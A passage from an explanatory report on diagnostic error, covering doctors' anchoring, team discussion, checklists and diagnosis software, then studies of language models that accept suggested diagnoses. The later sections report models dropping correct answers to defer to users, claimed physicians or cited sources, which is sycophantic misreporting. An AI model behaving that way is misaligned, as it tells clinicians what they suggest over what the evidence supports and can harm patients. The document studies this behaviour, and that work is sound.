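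In both countries the effect of copying was modest, perhaps because a second reader who sees the first decision still has the whole mammogram to examine. The breathless woman's ward doctor is in a weaker position because much of the evidence, as well as the first opinion, comes from the emergency doctor's notes. Practice on blinding second readers to the first decision also varies. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, European guidelines make no recommendation on blinding.

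### What discussion can add

Votes can't combine findings that different people hold. Suppose the nurse has seen the breathless woman's swollen calf but not her X-ray, and the doctor has seen the X-ray but not the calf. Both know her history. Using the likelihoods from the start of her case, the odds of heart failure against a clot are 9:6 for the nurse and 9:3 for the doctor. Each would vote for heart failure, and so would a colleague who knew only her history, at 9:1. But if the nurse and the doctor tell each other what they saw, the odds become 9:18, so a clot is twice as likely as heart failure. A unanimous vote would have picked the less likely diagnosis, and more voters with the same partial information would not have helped.

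Discussion can also help when everyone has the same information. Hautz, Kämmer and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Performance by Medical Students Working Individually or in Teams*, gave 88 students in Berlin six simulated patients with breathing trouble. Pairs diagnosed 67.8 per cent of the cases correctly, compared with 50.0 per cent for students working alone.

Pairs might do better simply because two people are more likely than one to include someone who knows the answer. To check this, Hautz and colleagues paired up students who had worked alone and took the more confident student's diagnosis each time. These simulated pairs were right 56.7 per cent of the time, significantly less often than the real pairs. Talking seems to have helped, perhaps by letting partners correct each other's reasoning. But a better rule than confidence for choosing between the two answers might have narrowed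 the gap.

The advantage was smaller in a later experiment with 109 students. In *Collaboration during the diagnostic decision-making process*, Kämmer, Ernst and colleagues (2023) separated two parts of diagnosis: interpreting test results such as X-rays, and combining results that someone has already interpreted. Pairs were about 5 percentage points more accurate than individuals across the two tasks.

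Kämmer and colleagues also simulated pairs from students who had worked alone. The real pairs scored 0.51 and 0.49 on the two tasks, where 1 is perfect, about the same as the more knowledgeable member of a simulated pair (0.48 and 0.47). Choosing the better of the two answers on every question would have given 0.59 and 0.64. Members of real pairs probably gave up some correct answers during discussion or never mentioned them.

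Beginners may have less to offer each other. *Comparing the Efficacy of Individual Approaches and Team-Based Approaches* found no significant difference between first-year students working alone, who averaged 7.44 points on ten questions, and teams of three, who averaged 7.52. The test may have been too easy to show a difference, since every student working alone got full marks on three of the questions.

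Discussion also has drawbacks. The Berlin pairs took about two minutes longer per case, and their confidence rose from 5.9 to 7.0 out of 10 but didn't predict any better whether they were right. In Kämmer and colleagues' study, pairs produced a narrower range of wrong diagnoses than individuals did, which suggests that pooling several pairs' answers would cancel out fewer errors. People who discuss a case before giving their own answers can fall silent or conform, as the nurse did when the consultant announced that the woman's heart failure was back.

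### Judging first and discussing afterwards

One compromise is for each person to form a judgment alone before they compare their views. Writing the judgment down first should make it easier to stand by, as it did for Deutsch and Gerard's students. It also shows others that the judgment is independent. If the nurse records a possible clot before the ward round, the consultant can see that the nurse isn't just repeating his opinion.

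Blinded screening in England already works much like this. In the trial that supplied Cooper and colleagues' data, 33 of the 46 centres had a group of readers settle disagreements by consensus, and the other centres used a third reader. Cooper and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the trial, which found that two readers with arbitration recalled fewer women and detected more cancers than one reader would have. This supports separate reading followed by a second look, but it doesn't show how much the discussion contributed.

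A similar procedure can combine people with AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule under which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. The study applied this rule to existing data from ten sets of decisions, four of them medical, and compared it with showing the AI's answer to one person who then decides. The rule was more accurate in all ten, by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

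The advantage came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. The tie-breaker sided with the AI in 71 per cent of these, while people who saw the AI's advice after forming their own view adopted it in only 34 per cent. Judging first can make people cling to their first answer, and using a fresh judge avoids this.

When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the tie-breakers went against the AI's answer only 47 per cent of the time, whereas people who received the wrong advice kept their own right answer 80 per cent of the time. The tie-breakers hadn't seen the AI's answer, which suggests that the same cases mislead people and machines. The tie-break rule still did better overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. It also used an extra person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the data, so a fairer comparison would have given the advised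 person a colleague to consult too.

None of these studies tested whether doctors do better when they judge a case separately before discussing it than when they discuss it from the start. The best argument for judging separately first is that it reveals disagreements that conversation might hide. Hautz and colleagues found that the confidence ratings of the two partners in a pair differed by an average of 1.79 points when their shared diagnosis was wrong, compared with 1.16 when it was right. Asking each person privately how sure they are might therefore help to identify cases that need another look.

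Discussing only the disagreements works best when everyone has seen the same evidence, as with two readers of one mammogram. The nurse who saw only the calf and the doctor who saw only the X-ray would both have written "heart failure". If they discussed only disagreements, they would miss the clot, so they need to compare their findings even when their diagnoses match.

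## What has reduced these errors in people?

The emergency doctor who admitted the breathless woman had no second person to check the diagnosis. Researchers have tried to help such doctors by teaching them about biases, making them re-examine a diagnosis, and showing them diagnoses they may not have considered. Most of the trials used written or simulated cases, and any benefit they found was usually small.

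### Teaching doctors about biases

Croskerry and others who blame biases for most errors recommend cognitive forcing strategies, rules that make a doctor stop and check at points where mistakes are common. For example, a doctor who finds a broken bone on an X-ray would then look for a second injury.

In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues taught cognitive forcing strategies to 145 final-year medical students in Canada. The 90-minute seminar covered availability bias and the habit of ending a search after finding one diagnosis. Another 46 students had the time for private study. More than three weeks later, both groups diagnosed test cases in an examination.

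| | Taught about biases | Not taught |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Named a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Found an uncommon diagnosis that resembled a common one | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Both groups suggested a second diagnosis more often when there was none to find, so they could not tell when a further search was worthwhile.

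The result does not rule out a modest benefit. With so few untaught students, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more, and the researchers did not assign students at random. They also suggest that students may reason too slowly to make the errors the seminar was meant to prevent, in which case experienced doctors might gain more. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals who learned about biases and how to counter them made fewer errors on written cases about bipolar disorder in children.

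Norman (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, concludes that teaching people to recognise biases does not reduce errors, while helping them reorganise their knowledge has small but consistent benefits. The Brazilian trial in which residents studied the features that separate similar diseases supports the conclusion about reorganising knowledge. The review *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* reports a much larger effect, a 77 per cent fall in errors, from an ongoing educational programme between physicians and neurosurgeons. But that programme also used a standard questionnaire, so the teaching may not account for the whole fall.

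### General reminders to stop and check

In one test, a checklist used at the moment of decision did not raise scores, though a reminder at that point might seem more useful than a seminar weeks earlier. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a checklist called SLOW. Its letters prompt doctors to ask whether they are sure, look for what is lacking, consider the opposite, and think of the worst case. Participants, from students to senior doctors, solved ten cases online, each written to trigger a bias. Those with the checklist averaged 2.8 correct answers, and those without it averaged 3.1.

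About three quarters of the people who started the study gave up or gave unusable answers, leaving 76 when the researchers had wanted about 168. Still, the plausible range for the checklist's effect runs from almost one case worse to about half a case better, so a large benefit is unlikely. The checklist also did not make people significantly slower, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether some clicked through it. In separate interviews, doctors who used SLOW while thinking aloud liked it, but such approval is evidently a poor guide to whether a checklist makes doctors more accurate. Some of those interviewed did make safer plans, even when they kept the wrong diagnosis.

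Other general checklists have done better. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* cites one that improved medical students' decisions in written cases. *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a 2026 review, still recommends checklists to guard against premature closure. One of them, TWED, asks about threats, what else the illness could be, the evidence, and anything affecting the doctor's judgment.

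A diagnostic time-out is a deliberate pause for the same purpose. *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* suggests that doctors use it to imagine that their diagnosis has turned out to be wrong. The breathless woman's doctor would imagine hearing in two days that she never had acute heart failure, and ask what could explain that. The exercise is sensible, but Réa-Neto and Vieira concede that no controlled trial supports the similar pauses they propose for intensive care.

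### Structured reflection

Structured reflection is a more specific task. The doctor lists the findings for and against each possible diagnosis, and those it doesn't explain, as in the 2010 experiment with look-alike cases. For the breathless woman, her history and high hormone level would support heart failure, but her clear lungs would count against it, and it would not explain why only one calf is swollen. A clot would explain the calf and fit the clear lungs. Writing this down makes the calf harder to overlook, provided the doctor has examined it.

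The best evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019), in *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, found an effect size of 0.38 for guided reflection. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary within a group. If doctors averaged 50 per cent on a test with a standard deviation of 20 points, guided reflection would raise their average to nearly 58 per cent.

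*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) covers a wider range of tools that doctors could use at work, in 29 controlled experiments with 2,732 participants. Without the three experiments that trained people with the tool beforehand, the effect size was 0.20, or 4 points on the same test. No group of studies showed a significantly larger effect than the others, so the higher figure for guided reflection does not show that reflection works better than other tools.

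Some of the apparent gain from reflection may come from trying again. In *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, doctors improved when they analysed their first ideas about patients with kidney problems, but the study had no comparison group that reconsidered the cases without a set method. About a third of the final diagnoses were still wrong, although each case contained enough information for a correct diagnosis.

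Matching the remedy to the error might help. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* recommends considering several hypotheses at the start to reduce anchoring, and deliberately looking for contrary evidence to reduce confirmation bias. But doctors can rarely tell which bias is affecting them, so a practical tool would probably need to address both.

### Lists of what to look for

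Some checklists contain medical content instead of advice about thinking. AHRQ, the US government agency for research on health care quality, summarises three trials of such lists. Medical students detected 50.1 per cent of the abnormalities on chest X-rays with a checklist and 41.9 per cent without one. Residents' accuracy rose from 46 to 51 per cent when they used a checklist for examining the heart, but only if they could get more information while using it. A checklist of possible diagnoses made no significant difference for family doctors seeing real patients.

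The heart checklist suggests a weakness in asking doctors to reconsider a case from memory. A doctor who never compared the breathless woman's calves can't get that finding by thinking harder about her case.

### Telling doctors how their patients fared

Feedback might reduce later errors by showing doctors which diagnoses were wrong and what they had missed. Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth found that immediate feedback appeared to help in experiments. In practice, any feedback may come weeks later, when the doctor has forgotten the details. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, a 2025 review, still treats systematic feedback as something for health systems to develop, and notes that clinicians have few incentives to use it. The case for feedback on patients' outcomes therefore rests mainly on these experiments and on the likelihood that people learn from mistakes they know about.

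### Software that lists possible diagnoses

Decades before language models, programmers built software that suggested possible diagnoses from a patient's findings. In a 1999 study of two such programs, Iliad and QMR, internists listed the correct diagnosis in 46.4 per cent of cases on their own and 50.8 per cent after using a program. The early programs were also laborious to use, with average consultation times ranging from 22 minutes to four hours.

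Isabel, a later program, needs only a few symptoms in ordinary words. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, doctors and students who consulted it added a clinically important diagnosis in 12.5 per cent of 751 attempts at a case. But in 44 attempts, they dropped an important test they had planned. When Isabel was available for real patients in children's clinics, junior doctors sought and read its advice only about 2 per cent of the time.

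Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues tried giving the advice before doctors asked for it in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (2014). They randomly assigned 297 English family doctors to three groups, and each doctor diagnosed nine simulated patients by asking for information. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses after reading only the patient's background and main complaint. The list averaged 17 conditions, always included the right one, and stayed on screen for at least 20 seconds. A second group chose a diagnosis and a plan, then saw the conditions their questions had not yet excluded, and could investigate further or change their minds. The third group had no help.

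| | No list | List before questions | List after diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 69% | 65% |

The early list produced about one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 patients, a statistically significant gain over no list. The late list's gain was not significant. Doctors with the early list did not take significantly longer or ask for more information.

The early approach also worked in more realistic consultations. Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, had 34 family doctors see actors playing patients. The doctors diagnosed 49.5 per cent of cases correctly with their usual records system and 58.3 per cent with a version that listed possible diagnoses at the start and reordered them as the doctor entered findings. The session with the new version always came second, so doctors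 may have been more at ease by then, although they did not improve significantly within either session. Their certainty also rose, from 7.6 to 8.0 out of 10, so a list of alternatives does not always make doctors less sure.

### Does the advice have to come first?

Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021) reached a seemingly opposite result in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*. They gave 190 Canadian students, residents and practising doctors 16 written cases, many of them very hard. One group used Isabel after reading only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and the other after reading the full case. The table shows how often the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere on a participant's list.

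| Stage | Used Isabel early | Used Isabel late |
|---|---|---|
| After the main complaint | 12% | 11% |
| After early use of Isabel | 19% | – |
| After the full case | 25% | 21% |
| After late use of Isabel | – | 30% |

Early use added more diagnoses to the list (2.3 on average, against 0.9), but late use left more people with the right one. The third row helps explain this. It compares the two groups when both had read the same material but only one had used Isabel. Among students, 24 per cent of those who had used it had the right diagnosis, against 13 per cent of those who had not. The figure for practising doctors was 25 per cent in both groups, so the early suggestions had apparently brought nothing to mind for them that the full case would not have. Late use then raised the doctors' figure from 25 to 30 per cent. Some of that rise may have come from going back over the list, since the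 study had no comparison group that did so without the software.

The doctors' tasks differed between the two studies. Kostopoulou and colleagues' late group had already chosen one diagnosis and a plan, so they had to give up their own diagnosis to accept a better one. Sibbald and colleagues' participants could add a diagnosis without giving anything up, and Sibbald and colleagues think this difference may explain why late advice worked for them. These participants also had all the findings in front of them, whereas the family doctors had only what they had asked for.

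If a doctor's first hypothesis affects which questions they ask and how they interpret the answers, advice should help more when it comes early. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* makes this argument, and it fits the earlier experiments in which physicians read neutral findings as support for their leading diagnosis. But Kostopoulou and colleagues' trial does not prove it. Doctors who got the advice late were only four points less accurate than those who got it early, with overlapping margins of error. The early list did not measurably change how much information doctors sought, though it may have changed which questions they asked or how they interpreted the answers.

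The timing results suggest that anchoring depends on more than what comes first. Doctors who have formed an early impression can still add a diagnosis to a list, but committing to a single answer may make a later suggestion hard to use, especially if they have stopped collecting evidence. A proper test would give doctors the same late advice and vary only whether they had already committed to a single answer.

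### A trial with real patients

*Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the diagnostic program Isabel in four Swiss emergency departments. The departments alternated between periods with and without it. The 1,204 patients had abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or vague symptoms. The researchers looked for signs of a poor diagnosis within 14 days: a changed diagnosis, unplanned care, unexpected intensive care or death. They found at least one of these signs in 18 per cent of patients both with and without Isabel.

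The odds with Isabel could plausibly have been 29 per cent lower or 30 per cent higher, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. The outcome was also a rough measure, since specialists who reviewed a sample of the patients with one of these signs found a missed opportunity for diagnosis in only 54 per cent. Residents discussed every patient with a senior doctor, who may have caught some errors that Isabel would otherwise have prevented.

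Hautz and colleagues describe the use of Isabel in their Swiss trial as early, but residents consulted it after taking a history and examining the patient. By then the residents had probably formed a hypothesis, and they chose which findings to enter. Hautz and colleagues cite Sibbald and colleagues as finding that early use produced better lists, but those lists were only longer, not more likely to contain the right diagnosis. In the Swiss trial, nearly four in five patients in both groups left the emergency department with no alternative diagnosis on record, so using Isabel does not seem to have led residents to keep more possibilities open. The trial also excluded patients referred by another doctor with a diagnosis, some of whom might have benefited most from a list of alternatives.

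### What a useful tool would do

These results suggest a short specification for a tool that helps doctors avoid anchoring and premature closure. The trials support some parts of the specification much better than others.

| What the tool should do | For the breathless woman | Support from trials |
|---|---|---|
| Add plausible alternatives | List a clot among the possible causes | Good in simulations, but no benefit in the Swiss emergency departments |
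| Name the finding that does not fit | Point out that her lungs are clear | Indirect: structured reflection includes this step, but the doctor does it |
| Supply the fact that discriminates | Explain that a clot often causes swelling in only one leg | Indirect: the Brazilian residents learned such facts a week earlier |
| Act before the doctor commits to a diagnosis | Show the list before the doctor questions her | Good in simulations when compared with no help, but not shown to beat late advice |
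| Prompt a real re-examination afterwards | Ask the doctor to compare her calves | Limited: the heart checklist helped only when residents could get more information |

The tool would have to message the doctor at least twice. It can suggest a clot as soon as she arrives, but it can't take her clear lungs into account until she has had an X-ray. The later message should send the doctor back to the patient for a specific finding that could change the diagnosis, for example by asking "Are both calves the same size?" A question like "Are you sure?" resembles the general questions in SLOW, which did not help.

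None of these trials tested the whole combination. The 2017 software came closest. It listed alternatives at the start, updated their order during the consultation, and let doctors open each diagnosis to see its typical symptoms and signs. Its benefit can't be credited to any one of these features. A language model could in principle do everything in the table. *Do clinicians listen to decision support that disagrees with them?* covers trials of such models with clinicians.

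## Why do language models accept a diagnosis suggested to them?

A language model is less likely to list a clot among the possible causes of the woman's breathlessness, or to ask her doctor to compare her calves, if the doctor has already told it that she has heart failure. Training on people's preferences partly explains this, but a model could come to agree with the doctor in at least three ways.

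If a model were anchoring, the words "heart failure" would shift its answer towards that diagnosis no matter who supplied them. A line in the patient's history would have as much effect as a doctor's opinion, and early mentions would probably have the most effect.

If models accept a suggested diagnosis out of social deference, how readily they accept it would depend on who suggests it. A model might favour whatever its user believes, or whatever someone with a title says, regardless of how much that person is likely to know.

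A model that updates reasonably would treat the doctor's opinion as evidence, since the doctor has examined the woman and the model has not. Her history, calf and X-ray put the odds of heart failure against a clot at 9:18. Suppose that, among patients with these findings, doctors say "heart failure" four times as often when it is the cause as when a clot is. The doctor's opinion then changes the odds to 36:18, so a model that favoured a clot should now favour heart failure. If the model had also seen a scan that showed a clot, the opinion would change the odds from 9:540 to 36:540, raising the probability of heart failure only from about 2 to 6 per cent.

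An expert's opinion should change a model's answer often when the model is unsure and rarely when it is sure. Many researchers look for this pattern, but it can't establish that a model is updating reasonably. If the opinion multiplied the odds of a diagnosis by four, the model's answers would change equally often whether it was weighing the opinion as evidence or deferring to the expert. To distinguish the two, researchers have to keep the claim the same and vary who makes it, or how much that person is likely to know.

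### Anchoring without anyone's opinion

Triage nurses decide how urgently each patient needs care. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, conversations between a triage nurse and a patient. The models had to choose a level on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5, and nobody in the conversation suggested one. They answered after the first four turns, which contain the patient's main complaint, then at three later points and again at the end of the conversation.

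The main test used 425 conversations that a language model had written from real emergency records. Srirag and colleagues measured how closely the models' answers agreed with the correct levels, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when they saw the complete written record. With the conversations, they scored 0.32 to 0.47 after the main complaint and 0.33 to 0.46 after everything else, including the patient's history and vital signs. Two of the six models got significantly worse as they read on.

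Srirag and colleagues then edited the conversations to find out which part the answers depended on.

| Edit | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Delete the main complaint | Falls by up to 0.21 at the first point, and by 0.01 to 0.09 at the end |
| Move the main complaint to the end | Same as deletion until the complaint appears, then within about 0.03 of the original |
| Delete a stretch of later turns | Changes by about 0.05 at most |
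| Shuffle the turns | Falls by 0.09 to 0.25 at the first point, but changes by 0.03 at most at the end |

A complaint worked about as well at the end of the conversation as at the beginning, so its content seems to matter more than its position. That differs from the classical anchoring effect, in which people start from a number and adjust too little. The complaint also deserves a lot of weight, because the index's rules begin with it. The problem seems to be that the models gained so little from the rest of the conversation.

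Some of the results fit anchoring poorly. By the end of the conversation, deleting the complaint made a significant difference to only three of the six models. In the four models whose probabilities the researchers could read, the typical probability of the correct level fell by a factor of two to six during the conversation. Anchoring alone would have made that probability rise too little, not fall. Srirag and colleagues describe this as a failure to integrate evidence, which seems the safer description. The models could pick out warning signs from the later turns when asked, but didn't use them well in choosing a level.

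Three emergency clinicians did far better on 50 of the same conversations, scoring between 0.89 and 0.94, while the models scored between 0.01 and 0.30. At each point, both could commit to a level or read on. Most models committed after a quarter or half of the remaining conversation, and the clinicians tended to wait longer. The clinicians also co-wrote the paper, and the conversations were artificial, but neither fact is likely to explain such a large gap.

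These results involve triage levels rather than diagnoses, but they suggest that a referral headed "known heart failure" could bias a model towards that answer even if the doctor leaves her own opinion out of her question. In Schmidt and colleagues' experiments, distracting findings presented early lowered ChatGPT's accuracy, which suggests the same thing.

### The same opinion from someone else

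Researchers can isolate deference to the user by keeping an opinion the same and changing who holds it. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models how likely an outcome was, using three versions of each prompt. The first gave only some evidence, the second added that a named person, such as Emily, believed the outcome would occur, and the third replaced the name with "I". If "I believe" shifts the model's answer more than "Emily believes", the difference is due to the opinion being the user's.

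None of the tasks was medical. The models predicted how conversations would end, and judged whether actions were moral and whether behaviour would be acceptable in a particular country. The table shows the probability a model would give if it started at 50 per cent and moved by the average shifts that Atwell and colleagues report.

| Model | Someone else believes it | The user believes it |
|---|---|---|
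| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 57% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 66% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 48% | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 49% | 76% |

In all six models, the user's opinion had a significantly larger effect than someone else's opinion, but the difference was small in some models and very large in others. About four fifths of GPT-4o mini's shift also occurred when the opinion belonged to someone else, while the two Llama models shifted only in response to the user's opinion. All six models are small or old by current standards.

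Atwell and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with each other. They asked each model for the probability of the outcome before the evidence, and for the probability of the evidence with and without the outcome. They could then use Bayes' rule to calculate what the model's probability should be after the evidence. For example, a model that starts at 90 per cent for heart failure, and rates a swollen calf as six times as likely with a clot as with heart failure, should come down to 60 per cent. If it gives 75 per cent instead, and a doctor's opinion raises that to 85, the opinion has increased the error. If it gives 45 per cent, and the opinion raises that to 55, the error shrinks by luck. Both patterns appeared in the results, so a model can look more rational because one fault offsets another.

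This method needs some changes before we can learn much from it about doctors. It gives the opinion no weight in calculating the right answer, which makes sense when neither the user nor Emily has special knowledge. But a doctor asking about her own patient does, so a model may be behaving sensibly if it trusts her more than it trusts a colleague who has never met the patient. The comparison should therefore be with another doctor who has examined the same patient.

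### Do models switch when they are sure?

In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate deference from updating by measuring the model's uncertainty first. Using a method they call MUSE, they ask a model the same ten-option question repeatedly (100 times for most models, 50 for GPT-5.4) and record how much its answers vary. They then start a new conversation and have the model choose from only four of the options, one of them correct. After it answers, they suggest another option, always a wrong one, and ask the model to choose between that and its original answer.

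On questions about diagnosis, the seven models switched to the new option an average of 29.0 per cent of the time when all the repeated answers had agreed, and 39.6 per cent when they had not. Guo and colleagues call switching in the unanimous cases "pure sycophancy" and attribute the additional switching in the other cases to uncertainty. They liken pure sycophancy to Deutsch and Gerard's normative influence, and the additional switching to informational influence.

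The increase varied widely between models. Llama 3.3 70B switched 24.9 per cent of the time after unanimous answers and 48.2 per cent after mixed ones, while GPT-5.4 hardly differed, at 16.6 and 18.1 per cent. The average rate across all the diagnosis questions was 31.3 per cent, and excluding the uncertain ones lowers it by only 2.3 points, so by this measure uncertainty explains little of the switching on diagnosis. It explained much more on economics questions, where the rate rose from 10.1 per cent after unanimous answers to 37.6 per cent after mixed ones.

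But a model can give unanimous answers without being certain. A doctor who thinks heart failure is 60 per cent likely will name it every time someone asks for the single best diagnosis, and a model may do the same. Unanimous answers show that the model reliably picks one option, but not how strongly the evidence favours that option. Chance can also produce unanimous answers, though this is a smaller problem. A model that gave a different answer 3 per cent of the time would still be unanimous in about one of every 20 sets of 100 repetitions.

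Another problem with the "pure sycophancy" label is that the message in the main experiment only told the model to consider an alternative option, and nobody claimed to believe it. The option had not been on the shortlist of four, so its appearance was a reason to think again. The model may also have taken the request for a final decision as a hint that its first answer was wrong. Guo and colleagues could have estimated how much of the switching this explains by asking models to reconsider without suggesting an alternative.

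A further test varied the wording of the message and bears more directly on deference. Models generally switched answers more when the user said "I believe" than after the neutral message, and more still when the message attributed the suggestion to an expert (an attending physician for the medical questions, a panel of senior economists for the economics questions). On the economics questions, citing the panel made Mistral and Qwen models switch more even when their earlier answers had been unanimous. It made GPT-5.4 switch more mainly when its earlier answers had varied. GPT-5.4's pattern looks more like reasonable updating, because an expert's view should matter most when the model has little else to base its answer on.

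Older models also tended to give in more often when they had less reason to trust their own answer. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, compared questions that six models had originally answered correctly with questions they had got wrong. When o3-mini reasoned step by step, it accepted a user's wrong suggestion on 1.3 per cent of the questions it had got right and 7.0 per cent of those it had got wrong. Treating the suggestion as evidence would produce this difference if the model was less sure of its wrong answers. But most of the models gave up correct answers much more often than o3-mini did.

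### A user's opinion and a verified source

Feng and colleagues found that "A Stanford professor suggests" generally had more effect than "I think the answer might be" in five of their six models. This shows that people outside the conversation can have more influence on a model than its user. The two phrases differ in both who makes the suggestion and how expert that person is, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

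In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked models trivia questions and added a note that endorsed a wrong answer. The note either cited "the verified source" or came from a user who claimed to be a domain expert and was "pretty sure". Citing the verified source changed between 45 and 88 per cent of correct answers in seven of eight models, and in most of them it had more effect than the user's claim.

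To answer a prompt, a language model first turns it into long lists of numbers, its internal activity. Kumar and Chopra averaged this activity over prompts with the source note and over the same prompts without any note, and took the difference between the two averages as a signal of the source. They calculated a signal of the user in the same way. They could then remove either signal while the model was working, without changing the text of the prompt. The table shows, in percentage points, how removing each signal changed the share of wrong answers that followed the note.

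| Model family | Source signal removed: follows the source | Source signal removed: follows the user | User signal removed: follows the source | User signal removed: follows the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | −70 | −17 | −11 | −42 |
| GPT-OSS | −78 | +8 | −9 | −16 |
| OLMo-3.1 | −64 | −37 | 0 | −34 |

In all three families, removing the user signal made models much less likely to follow a mistaken user but had little or no effect on how often they followed a mistaken source. Removing the source signal was less selective, and in OLMo-3.1 it reduced agreement with users about as much as removing the user signal did. The two signals are very similar overall, and Kumar and Chopra suggest that both mostly reflect that someone has endorsed an answer and, to a small extent, who endorsed it. In a fourth family, they couldn't separate the effect of the source from that of the model's general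 role as an assistant.

If this carries over to medicine, a developer could stop a model from deferring to its user and leave it just as likely to defer to a diagnosis in the chart. This is an inference, because Kumar and Chopra did not test diagnoses, and they altered running models instead of retraining them. But they also placed the wrong endorsement in a system message or a retrieved document, which is closer to how a model would read a chart. In those tests, removing the source signal lowered agreement by about 20 to 31 points, and removing the user signal lowered it by less.

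The breathless woman's ward doctor might therefore follow the good advice to leave her own opinion out of the question, but still suggest a diagnosis by pasting in notes that say "acute heart failure" four times. A model that discounted every diagnosis in a chart would also be a poor adviser, because those diagnoses are usually right. Kumar and Chopra did not check whether their altered models could still learn from a correct source.

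### Does it matter that the user is a doctor?

If a model treats opinions as evidence, it should give a physician's opinion on a medical question more weight than a layperson's. Two large experiments gave conflicting results on whether claims of expertise have any effect.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven small models on multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. When the user wrote "I believe the right answer is" and named a wrong option, the models chose that option 63.7 per cent of the time on average. Describing the user as a beginner, an intermediate or an expert changed a model's rate by no more than 4.4 per cent. Changing the grammatical person had a larger effect, as models agreed more often with an expert who wrote "I believe" than with one the prompt referred to as "they", by an average of 13.6 per cent. A model that weighed only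 the evidence would agree equally often with both, since their expertise is the same.

Wang and colleagues also examined the internal activity of two of the models. The activity differed clearly between first-person and third-person prompts but barely changed with the user's level of expertise. This is apparently why the user's credentials didn't affect the models' answers.

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, found that credentials did matter. They gave five larger models 500 consumer-health questions, each paired with a plausible but false claim, which a physician had checked. The user made the claim either with the question or as a challenge after the model had answered correctly. The table shows how often the models accepted the false claim.

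| The user claims to be | Claim made with the question | Claim made after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A layperson | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| A nurse | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| A medical student | 3.0% | 8.2% |
| A physician | 2.9% | 9.0% |

After adjustment for differences between questions and models, the odds that a model gave in to a challenge were 2.6 times as high when it came from a physician as when it came from a layperson. This is consistent with models either updating on the physician's expertise or deferring to the title. Updating explains the results for medical students less well, because the models gave in to them much more often than to nurses, and there is no obvious reason to think that students are more reliable.

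The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Wang and colleagues' models had only about seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and answered with a single letter. Ping and colleagues used models with up to 235 billion parameters, which answered in full sentences and gave in far less often. Larger models may be better at recognizing who the user is. Kumar and Chopra also cite a study by Joswin and colleagues in which stronger professional authority caused larger drops in accuracy on medical questions. So a doctor's title will probably have some influence on a current model, even though it had almost none on small models in 2025.

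### Early suggestions and later challenges

In the same experiment, models gave in to 7.0 per cent of later challenges and 2.5 per cent of early suggestions. This counts against a simple version of anchoring. If early content had the most influence, a false claim should work best when it arrives with the question.

The rate for later challenges covers only conversations in which the model's first answer was correct, while the rate for early suggestions also includes questions the model might have got wrong anyway. This difference probably makes later challenges look less effective than they were, since models should be better at defending answers they know. But it isn't settled whether early suggestions or later challenges are more effective. Ping and colleagues note that an earlier study, SycEval, found more sycophancy when the false claim came with the question.

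Evidence from the user also had opposite effects at the two stages. Ping and colleagues had some users cite invented articles or guidelines. Several invented sources raised the rate for early suggestions from 2.0 to 3.1 per cent but lowered the rate for later challenges from 8.7 to 5.7 per cent. In the two models whose written reasoning they analysed, more of the reasoning went into assessing the user's claims when those claims came later, so the models may have been more likely to notice that the sources were dubious. (*Does an agreeable model make a clinician's error worse?* describes Lopez and colleagues' work on the arguments that clinicians use.)

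Uncertainty can't explain all of the later failures. Ping and colleagues put the verified answer in the model's instructions in half the conversations. Models still abandoned a correct answer after 6.3 per cent of challenges, compared with 7.8 per cent without the verified answer. A model given the right answer has little reason to treat an unsupported objection as important evidence, so deference is the more likely cause.

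### One switching rate, several behaviours

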